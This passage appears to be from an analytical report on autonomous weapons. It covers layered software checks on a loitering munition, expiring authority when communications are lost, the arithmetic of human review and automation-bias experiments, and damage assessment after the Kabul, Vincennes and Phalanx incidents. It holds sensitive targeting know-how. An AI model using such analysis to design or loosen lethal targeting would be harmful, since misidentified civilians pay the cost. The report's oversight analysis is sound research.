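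Software can treat "unknown" as "pass" by accident. Suppose the munition keeps a list of friendly units' positions and checks the distance to each one. If the link fails before any reports arrive, the list is empty, no unit on it is within 100 metres, and the check passes. To prevent this, the software has to record when the list was last complete and treat an old or missing list as "unknown". The same applies to the no-strike list. The crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz had taken off without theirs, and software that treated a missing list as an empty one would have found no protected site nearby.

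The six checks also protect very unevenly against different errors. Only the identity check is designed to tell the crane truck from a launcher. The vehicle's position, the time, the clinic, the patrol and the commander's permission could all be the same in either case.

### What the checks cost

If each of the six checks independently passes 95 per cent of proper targets, about 74 per cent (0.95⁶) will pass all six. With four launchers in the box, the munition would be allowed to attack about 2.9 of them on average. For 95 per cent of proper targets to pass all six, each check would have to pass about 99.1 per cent.

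The result is different if the checks fail together, as when a lost radio link can make both the friendly positions and the commander's authority unknown. If all six checks wrongly stopped the same 5 per cent of targets, 95 per cent would still pass. If each wrongly stopped a different 5 per cent, only 70 per cent would pass. Designers therefore need to record the six results together for each target, because the separate pass rates are consistent with any overall rate from 70 to 95 per cent.

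When the 200 civilian trucks are included, the identity check passes an average of 3.8 launchers and 4.0 trucks at the error rates assumed earlier. If the other five checks stop launchers and trucks at the same rate, they reduce these figures to about 2.9 and 3.1. The five checks then cut the number of attacks by almost a quarter but do not improve precision, since slightly more than half of the remaining attacks would still hit trucks.

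Some wrongly blocked attacks are only delayed, because the system can try again. If the causes of wrongful blocks were independent from one attempt to the next, a second attempt would raise the share of launchers that passed from 74 to 93 per cent. But a missing patrol report may stay missing, and a second look also adds to the risk of misidentifying a truck as a launcher.

Commanders will be under pressure to loosen the checks because they will hear about launchers that escaped and later fired on their aircraft, but may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a vehicle they hit was a truck. Suppose staff lower the identity threshold so that it passes 99 per cent of launchers instead of 95, which raises the false-alarm rate from 2 to 6 per cent. After the other checks, the munition would attack about 0.1 more launchers and 6.2 more trucks on average, but staff who counted only launchers would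 record a small improvement.

Better information is usually a safer way to reduce the number of blocked attacks than loosening the checks. If a patrol reports every two minutes, the munition will get fewer "unknown" results without being allowed to attack any closer to the patrol. Designers can also have the munition record which check blocked each attack. If most were blocked because patrol reports were missing, there is little reason to change the identity threshold. Requiring two people to approve any change, as Arkin does for legal rules, would at least make it harder to lower a threshold quietly during a battle.

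As with classifiers that decline doubtful cases, the right thresholds depend on the consequences of holding fire. Thresholds that suit a ship's last defence against a missile would be too loose for an optional attack on a parked vehicle.

### When communications are lost

The US Department of Defense says that an unmanned system should enter a safe state after an unexpected loss of communications lasting longer than a set time, and that the control station should alert the operator. The system should be able to distinguish this from a planned loss, such as when an aircraft flies behind a mountain. The appropriate safe state depends on where the system is and what it was doing. A drone might return to base, fly to a preset recovery point or, if it cannot return, crash in a preselected area.

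A badly chosen safe state can create new problems. In one of the department's examples, an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. In another, a drone that lost its link would have kept flying out of range because nobody had programmed a return route. The launcher munition carries a live warhead, so if it holds fire, it still needs somewhere to land or a place where it can destroy itself without hurting anyone.

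DSP-14 says that during unexpected communications problems, a weapon should not select individual targets or specific target groups that an operator had not already selected. The wording is ambiguous about target groups in the same way as Directive 3000.09. Depending on the reading, the launcher munition must stop attacking altogether or may continue against "the launchers in this box".

If a munition must always stop its attack when its link fails, the enemy could protect every launcher in the area with a cheap jammer. But a munition that continues without its link may carry out an order that its commander has cancelled. Expiring authority is a compromise that lets the munition continue for a limited time without contact, after which it must stop.

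Suppose permission lasts 15 minutes and the command post renews it every five. Permission then lapses only after three consecutive renewals fail. If each renewal independently has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that any given three all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Occasional interference therefore rarely stops the mission, while continuous jamming stops it within 15 minutes. A commander who expects heavy jamming could choose a longer period, but a cancelled order could then remain in effect longer.

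An authorisation can expire as long as the system has a working clock, even if a message revoking it would not get through. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing or revoking a system's permission if its software changes without authorisation, but the change would be detected only at the next verification event, and a munition out of contact might not have one before it attacks. Munitions often take the time from satellite signals, so spoofing might set the clock back and keep an authorisation in force after it should have expired. An internal clock set before launch avoids this.

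Delayed commands can be dangerous when communications return. If an operator orders a drone to fire just before the link fails, the order may arrive ten minutes later, when a bus has stopped beside the target. The department recommends considering time limits on safety-significant commands and on undelivered messages. With such a limit, the drone would discard the late order and the operator would have to look at the target again.

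## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

If the launcher munition's classifier mistakes the crane truck for a launcher, none of the other software checks will stop the attack. A person looking at the same picture might notice the hook on the crane. Human verification means a person examines a proposed target before weapon release and has the power to refuse it. Its value depends on what that person can see and whether they are willing to overrule the machine.

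### Approving each attack, vetoing attacks or approving the mission

People can be involved in the launcher munition's attacks in several ways. The times in the table are based on the assumptions that the munition can circle for a few minutes and that it dives from 1,000 metres away at 50 metres per second.

| What the person does | What they see | Time to look | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
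| Approves each attack | The actual vehicle | A few minutes, while the munition circles | No attack |
| Can veto an attack | The actual vehicle | About 20 seconds, during the dive | The attack goes ahead |
| Approves the mission | The target profile, the map and test results | Hours or days before launch | No launch |

A munition that needs approval for every attack is semi-autonomous. The operator may have information that the munition lacks, for instance from a second drone or a telephone call to a patrol. But approval requires a working link, and a target such as a launcher may drive away while the operator is deciding.

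With a veto, the operator sees the same vehicle but must use part of the 20 seconds to notice the alert and work out what the picture shows. The order to break off must also arrive while the munition can still turn away.

A commander who approves only the mission has the most time but never sees the vehicle. This approval doesn't count as human verification here, because there is no proposed target to refuse. It can still prevent wrong engagements, for example if the commander sees that a market road crosses the box and moves the box.

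### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 6 of the 10 wrong targets and 5 per cent of the 90 right ones. Attacks then go ahead on 4 wrong targets and 85.5 right ones, so 4.5 per cent of attacks are on wrong targets. If the reviewer rejects only 2 of the wrong targets, that share rises to 8.6 per cent, which is not much better than the 10 per cent without review.

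In general, if a share *w* of proposals is wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones and *f* of the right ones, then

share of attacks that are wrong = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

If *c* equals *f*, this comes to *w*. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong targets at the same rate reduces the number of attacks but does not make them more accurate.

Human review cannot make up for a poor detector. At the error rates assumed earlier, the launcher munition would on average flag 3.8 launchers and 4.0 trucks for review. The better of the two reviewers would approve 3.6 of the launchers and 1.6 of the trucks, so 31 per cent of attacks would still hit trucks.

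If the software is very good and only one proposal in 100 is wrong, the same reviewer still prevents 60 per cent of the wrong attacks, but rejects about eight good targets for every error caught. A commander may therefore see the review as a nuisance and be tempted to drop it.

The choice between approval and veto matters most when reviewers can't keep up. Suppose the better reviewer reviews only half of the original 100 proposals in time. If each attack needs approval, about 45 attacks go ahead and 2 of them are wrong. If the reviewer has only a veto, the 50 unexamined attacks go ahead too, and 7 of about 95 are wrong.

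The important figure, *c*, is hard to know in advance. A test on randomly chosen pictures would probably overstate it, because the reviewer has to catch the pictures the software got wrong, and some of those are difficult for people too. If the software misclassified the truck because of its outline, a person who sees little more than the outline may make the same mistake.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

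Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, lowers a reviewer's *c*. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, raises *f*.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a series of eight pictures, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember what the symbol was. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

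When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent of the time in the second (423 participants). They reversed their decision to fire or hold fire about as often. Their first answers had been right 72 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54 per cent in the first experiment and to 41 per cent, worse than chance, in the second.

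The robot told the participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its answers were random or whether their own answers had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to defer to an adviser who seems more capable, so the experiments mainly show how much influence a machine has over people who cannot check its answers.

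The task was also a memory puzzle, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resemble real military threat detection. It was not particularly stressful, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel. Participants did take the stakes seriously enough to be less willing to change their answer when it was "civilian" than when it was "enemy".

Aircraft identification is closer to a military job. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

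Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course on AI could make reviewers more deferential. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and many therefore had good reason to accept help.

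### Cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

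Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. These rates understate the danger for a reviewer because they leave out people whose first answer was already wrong and who stuck with it when the AI agreed.

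The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment cannot establish that. They were volunteers, they took the survey three years after the public did, and they were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Taking a 12-minute survey in an academic course is also very different from working in an operations room during an attack.

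Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. In the public sample, 702 people each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, or about 1,580 rounds, which is close to the 1,592 that the analysis covers.

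Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Reviewers who respond to such descriptions are protected from the machine's mistakes only to the extent that the descriptions are honest.

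The most realistic experiment, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), tested 36 active-duty US personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. They did a version of their own job, searching real sonar recordings to which the researchers had added artificial targets. In most sessions, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each one. They did four sessions of up to three hours while staying awake for more than 24 hours.

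With the software's help, participants' accuracy stayed stable as they grew more tired. But their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Real operators attach a confidence rating to each detection, and the rating helps determine what the navy sends to investigate. Commanders should therefore give less weight to the certainty of an operator who has gone a night without sleep.

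Each operator worked without the software only once, in the morning or early evening while still alert, so the experiment cannot show whether tired operators would have done worse without it. The software's hit and false-alarm rates are secret, and no operator had to decide whether to attack.

Experts also miss the machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent for very experienced ones. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists were doing their own job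 and had a medical image to examine. They were not under fire, but a perfect start followed by a 30 per cent error rate was unusually likely to mislead them.

People's own accounts are a poor guide to how much they defer to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. They may have been sincere, but someone who would never take moral advice from a machine may still accept its identification of a vehicle as a launcher.

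### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli decision-support software that reportedly flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants. It recommends targets but does not fire.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call alleged, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They allegedly did this even though a check of several hundred names had found that about 10 per cent were wrong.

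The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the relevant legal and military definitions.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They make this point only in a footnote and don't give the evidence. No independent audit of Lavender appears to be public. The army's rules may well have required a careful examination that some officers skipped, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

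If the allegations are accurate, the review would have caught very few mistakes. Checking that a target is male can reveal that a telephone has passed to a woman, but it cannot identify a man whom the software has wrongly flagged, so most of the 10 per cent would have remained. If the explanation about confidence levels is right, the problem began before the review, because a commander who accepts lower confidence adds wrong names to the list and gives reviewers more names to check.

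### The Vincennes

Reviewers can also make mistakes when the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them and fired about seven minutes after its takeoff.

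The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. It suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led sailors to unconsciously distort the data. Aegis displayed the aircraft's height, speed and transponder data, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Even so, Kahn and colleagues go further than the inquiry and write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot crews accepted a computer's wrong classification.

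Such errors also have causes other than time pressure. In one case CNA describes, American forces in a part of Afghanistan where attacks happened daily mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

A rule that a weapon must be "as safe as a human" therefore has to specify which people, how rested they are, what they can see and how long they have. The cadets and the public differed by 25 percentage points in practice on the same aircraft pictures. Without those details, a manufacturer could easily pass by comparing its weapon with an exhausted crew.

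### Certification instead of control

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks campaigners are wrong to demand "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Her article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) points out that the phrase could mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away, watching it with the power to abort, or approving its target in advance. She considers real-time control largely an illusion because it requires people to make lethal decisions under time pressure with too much imperfect information.

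Her main example is from northern Iraq in 1994. Two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had as much control over their missiles as campaigners for human control of weapons ask for. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

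Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and specify the conditions under which forces may attack it. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks commanders would have a duty to use a weapon that passed. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

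In 2019 she believed that the Tomahawk missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings. Machine vision fell far short of it for moving targets, so she wanted people to keep identifying those. In practice, her position at the time was closer to her opponents' than her criticism of human control suggests.

The 2026 strike on the school in Minab shows a weakness in the first kind of certificate because, according to the UN mission, the missiles worked but the approval was wrong. Cummings accepts that people make mistakes in choosing targets but maintains that it is then quite clear who is accountable. The investigation into Minab has not been published, which suggests that accountability was not clear in this case.

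The second kind of certificate depends on tests that may not exist. Cummings acknowledges that engineers cannot predict when a vision system will misidentify something, and any proof that a weapon is "better than a human" depends on which human it is compared with. A certificate also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test. A person watching the video may notice something that nobody anticipated, as the helicopter pilots over Uruzgan did when they saw brightly coloured clothes.

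Human review can also be combined with certification. Suppose a certified system proposes 100 targets and 4 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones would reduce the share of attacks on wrong targets from 4 per cent to 2.1 per cent. If there is time for review, it can make even a good system safer. Cummings's argument is much more persuasive when the choice is between a certified machine and a person with a few seconds to decide.

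Others share her doubts about the final decision to fire but would add human control elsewhere. CNA favours moving important tasks to earlier stages of targeting, as American forces did in Afghanistan, so that soldiers have fewer decisions to make under pressure. It also proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people, and suggests that using the autonomous weapon could count as a legal precaution if it does so less often. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, summarise a study by van Diggelen and colleagues in which soldiers, engineers and philosophers described what meaningful human control requires. Their answers covered organisations and technical design as well as the person in the loop. The ICRC's legal objection, by contrast, would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

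Both sides also have trouble assigning responsibility. *Who is controlling whom?*, a study of AI in security decisions, warns that people who formally control an AI system may become "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target will take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching. Certification could shift the blame to the people who tested and bought the weapon, but only if the law holds them responsible.

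### What makes reviewers better

The most promising measure is to give reviewers evidence that the machine did not use. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's answer independently, and that explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding. For the launcher munition, a picture from a second drone at a different angle would be more useful than a box around the vehicle and a score of 0.93, because it might show the reviewer the crane's hook.

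Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this in both experiments and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. A first answer helps little if the reviewer has no evidence to defend it. It would be more useful if a disagreement automatically blocked the attack until someone found the reason. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to deliberate before the machine's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They did not test such measures themselves, but they note that measures meant to make people think more analytically reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals.

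Even the order of a list can influence experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners assumed the order was the computer's ranking, and it affected how long they spent on each print. Hiding scores and rankings until the reviewer has looked at the target is an easy precaution.

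A reviewer's first judgement may also become less independent over time. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making the same errors after the researchers took it away. An officer who has reviewed the same software's proposals for six months may have picked up its errors in identifying launchers.

*Who is controlling whom?* raises the possibility of reversing the roles, so that a person proposes the action and software checks it. The person then has to form a judgement before there is a machine answer to accept. This suits planned strikes better than munitions that search for targets nobody has found yet.

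Limits on workload have less direct experimental support. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which combined less time with more hidden features, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. The effect is small, but even these rounds allowed 7 seconds for a single aircraft, with no others waiting.

The case for limiting the number of proposed targets rests mostly on the time that review takes. If Maven produced the 5,000 targets a day that it can reportedly handle, one reviewer on duty around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take 833 hours a day, or 104 eight-hour shifts. A headquarters that cannot staff those shifts has to limit the number of proposals or accept that most of them will get no real review.

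Reviewers also need practice at finding errors, and accurate software gives them little. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Too many false alarms make people rely on the system too little. Smith and colleagues mention a simulated drone task in which people responded less readily to alerts from a system that often raised false ones.

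One remedy is to add known wrong targets to the queue, as airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. This keeps reviewers alert and lets their commander measure *c*, the share of wrong targets they reject. If a reviewer rejects 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent, so the test has to run for weeks. The planted targets must also resemble the software's real mistakes, and the system must reliably block them from ever reaching a weapon.

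## What does damage assessment after a strike contribute?

Battle-damage assessment (BDA) is an estimate, made after an attack, of what the weapon hit and what effect it had. A commander can test reviewers by planting known mistakes in their queue, but the real mistakes come to light only after weapon release, if at all.

### Three phases

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment (BDA) into three phases. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, often within hours and from a single source such as the attacking aircraft's video. They then estimate how much of its function the target has lost. Finally, they estimate the effect on the wider target system, such as an air-defence network.

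Suppose a strike burns two of a launcher's four launch tubes but leaves the engine intact. The physical damage is moderate. The launcher can still drive and fire two missiles, so it has lost about half of its function. If the radar that guides all the launchers in the area still works, the network has lost very little. Destroying that radar could disable the whole network even if every launcher were undamaged.

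In all three phases of damage assessment, analysts normally assume that the target was identified correctly. For example, an analyst judging how badly a launcher is damaged has already assumed that it is a launcher.

Assessing civilian harm is separate from battle damage assessment (BDA). Investigators want to know who died, who was injured and what people lost, so they need witnesses, hospital records and names, which can take months to collect. Aerial video may show a collapsed roof but not the family underneath. Analysts can therefore rate a strike a success in BDA even when investigators find that it caused severe civilian harm.

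Battle damage assessment (BDA) helps determine whether an autonomous weapon should fire again during an engagement. Over many engagements, it provides the only field evidence of how often the system attacked the wrong target.

### Phalanx and the decision to fire again

Phalanx, the gun that defends warships at close range, assesses its own results. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only deployed weapon of its kind that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess kills by itself. It works in a loop:

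1. A search radar measures the position, speed and heading of nearby objects.
2. The computer discards objects that are moving away, cannot reach the ship, or are outside speed limits that the crew can adjust.
3. The gun turns towards a remaining object, and a more precise radar starts tracking it at a range of about 8 km.
4. At about 2 km, the gun either fires automatically or recommends firing to the operator, depending on its mode.
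5. The radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim.
6. The system judges whether the threat is over. If not, it keeps firing.

The crew can override the system, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they have very little time to do so. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the gun's effective range of about 1,490 metres in five seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes the weapons as designed to respond faster than humans can react.

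The sixth step, damage assessment, is difficult. Phalanx bullets contain no explosive. According to NavWeaps, they either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so badly that the rush of air tears it apart. In the second case, the missile may keep coming briefly after the fatal hit. The assessment also lags behind the shooting. Even ignoring air resistance, a bullet takes about 0.9 seconds to travel one kilometre, and the gun fires 75 a second, so nearly 70 bullets are already in the air when the first one arrives.

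If the gun stops too soon, a damaged missile may still hit the ship. Wreckage can also hit the ship after the target has been correctly judged destroyed. In February 1983 the frigate Antrim hit a target drone at close range during an exercise, and the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

The opposite error is to keep firing at something already destroyed. In October 1989, a Phalanx gun on the USS El Paso hit a target drone, classified the falling wreckage as still a threat, and fired again. Bullets struck the bridge of another American ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley. A Phalanx can also fire at something that was never dangerous. During the 1991 Gulf War, one on the frigate Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse Iraqi missiles, and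 four bullets hit the Missouri.

In an invented example of how the two errors trade off, each burst has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a missile and there is time for two bursts. The assessment between bursts misclassifies 10 per cent of surviving missiles as destroyed and 20 per cent of destroyed missiles as still dangerous.

| Policy | Missiles that get through | Engagements with a needless second burst |
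|---|---|---|
| Fire once | 30% | 0% |
| Always fire twice | 9% | 70% |
| Fire again only if the missile seems to have survived | 11.1% | 14% |

With these figures, assessment avoids most of the needless bursts but lets through about two more missiles in every hundred. A captain alone at sea might prefer always to fire twice, but the third policy looks much better when friendly ships are nearby.

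More generally, let *p* be the probability that the target is still dangerous, *k* the chance that another shot would stop it, *L* the harm it would do and *C* the cost of the shot, including the danger to others. Firing again is worthwhile if

*pkL* > *C*

If *k* is 0.7, *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, the system should fire again whenever *p* exceeds about 7 per cent. If people have gathered around the target and *C* rises to 35, *p* must exceed 50 per cent.

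This reasoning suits a missile approaching a ship better than a launcher on a farm track. By the time a second munition reaches the launcher, neighbours may be pulling the crew from the cab. The law protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, so no value of *L* would justify attacking them. The launcher is also unlikely to do any harm in the next five seconds, so there is usually time to check its condition properly before striking again.

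Sometimes nobody can establish the result of a strike. In July 2019 the US assault ship Boxer took action against two Iranian drones over the Strait of Hormuz. According to Air Force Times' *US Central Command now says it engaged 2 Iranian drones, not 1* (2019), the military said that one had crashed into the sea but could not confirm that the other was destroyed. Iran denied losing any. A system that can record only "destroyed" or "not destroyed" would have to record an unconfirmed result as fact for the second drone, so its designers should include "unknown" as an option.

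### Why "destroyed" says little about identity

An army would like to use damage assessments from a whole campaign to find out how often its munitions misidentified their targets. This is difficult with the launcher munition because it destroys itself along with its target. Unless it sent its images back first, the best record of the vehicle is lost.

Another munition of the same type could fly over to inspect the wreck, but its software might repeat the mistake. If the first munition classified the crane truck as a launcher, the second may classify the wreck as a burnt launcher. The second report would then match the first without adding new evidence. Fire and rubble can also destroy details that would expose the error, such as a crane's hook or a company's name on a door. An analyst would expect to see a long, twisted steel frame whether the truck had carried a crane or a launcher.

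Damage assessment can accurately find that a target was destroyed without showing that it was the right target. In 2003 a Patriot missile hit its target near Karbala, but the target was an American aircraft, and the pilot was killed. In September 2015 an air strike near Mosul destroyed the intended building, which was the home of Basim Razzo, an Iraqi businessman, and killed four members of his family. The American-led coalition posted genuine video of the strike online, but described it as the destruction of an Islamic State car-bomb factory.

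### Kabul, August 2021

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how a first damage assessment can reinforce the mistake that caused the strike. People, rather than an autonomous system, selected the target. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla.

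American drones followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. He was driving colleagues around the city and had filled containers with water to take home, but the people watching believed that he had visited a building used by the Afghan branch of Islamic State and that he and other men were loading explosives. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, a drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car, killing him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

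Later that day, US Central Command announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport. It reported significant secondary explosions, which it took as a sign that the car held a large quantity of explosives, and said it had no indication of civilian casualties. In another statement that day, it acknowledged reports of civilian deaths but again cited the explosions. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

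The apparent second explosion was weak evidence of a car bomb because ordinary things in a courtyard can also explode. Suppose a strike on a car bomb produces an apparent second explosion nine times in ten, and a strike on a harmless car parked near fuel or a gas cylinder does so three times in ten. Seeing a second explosion would then triple the odds of a bomb. An analyst who had started at 50 per cent should have moved to 75 per cent, leaving a one in four chance that the car was harmless.

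The correction came from outside the military. Within a day, relatives and neighbours told reporters that the dead were civilians. On 10 September, The New York Times published an investigation that used security-camera footage to trace Ahmadi's day, including the filling of the water containers, and found no sign of a large second blast at the house. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, the head of Central Command, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake. By then the military thought a propane tank might have caused the second explosion.

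Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The drone's video showed a child about two minutes before the missile launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. His recommendations included having someone in the room whose job is to challenge the team's assumptions.

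Some people in the military had known more than the early statements suggested. According to a New York Times report of January 2023, based on Central Command's own investigation, analysts thought within minutes that civilians might have died, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. American tests of damage reporting had shown similar blockages years earlier, when results failed to reach decision-makers and headquarters did not share the information they had.

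The truth about the Kabul strike was also unusually easy to find, because the house was in a capital city full of journalists, the victim's employer was American, and cameras had filmed his day. Investigators would have none of these advantages if a strike killed a truck driver on a farm track behind enemy lines.

### What CNA found about misidentification and missed harm

CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, and contrasts this with the common assumption that civilians die because they are near a valid target. In damage assessment, analysts checking a real launcher may find the bodies of civilians who died beside it, but if the "launcher" was a civilian vehicle, they have to reject the identification that justified the attack.

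CNA's cases also show how mistakes came to light. An hour after American soldiers in Kunar province attacked girls cutting grass in May 2011, killing one and wounding four, the district police told them of the mistake. In February 2010 American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police stationed with the snipers recognised him as a local farmer. Near Basra, the British unit under attack released red smoke and radioed the pilots. In each case, the victims or people who knew them reported the mistake, and the attackers were close enough or well enough connected to hear them.

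Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, has found that assessments based on aerial video often missed civilian casualties that ground investigations later confirmed. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found a much larger gap in Iraq. For a 2017 article in The New York Times Magazine, they visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes around Mosul and found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate that the coalition acknowledged. Their sample covered only a few areas, so the ratio may not hold for the whole campaign, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

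Counting civilian harm after strikes can reveal problems that are not apparent from the quality of the equipment. CNA reports that, in a 2013 study by Lewis, the rate of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. Many people had expected the reverse, because drones carry good cameras and small, precise weapons. Lewis attributed the difference to the targeting process around the drones, including a complicated chain of command and information that stayed in separate channels. CNA cautions that the finding applies to that period and setting.

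The counts are useful only if someone acts on them. In mid-2005 American forces in Iraq began tracking shootings of civilians at checkpoints and near convoys, and changed their guidance and tactics. According to CNA, commanders did not apply these changes in Afghanistan, where forces faced the same problem. Later, the US military put lessons from incidents into a handbook for every soldier deploying to Afghanistan.

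An army can estimate how many mistakes it has missed if it has two separate ways of finding them. Suppose analysts reviewing video find 4 wrong engagements by launcher munitions, reports from local people reveal 5, and 2 appear on both lists. The analysts found 2 of the 5 that local people reported, or 40 per cent. If they found the same share of all the mistakes, the total is 4 / 0.4, or 10, although the two lists together contain only 7. For lists of *a* and *b* cases with *m* in common, the estimate is

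total = *ab* / *m*

This assumes the two methods are independent. In practice, both may miss strikes in remote places, which would make the true total higher. The estimate is also very uncertain because there are so few cases. One more match between the lists would reduce it from 10 to 6.7.

### How well software assesses damage

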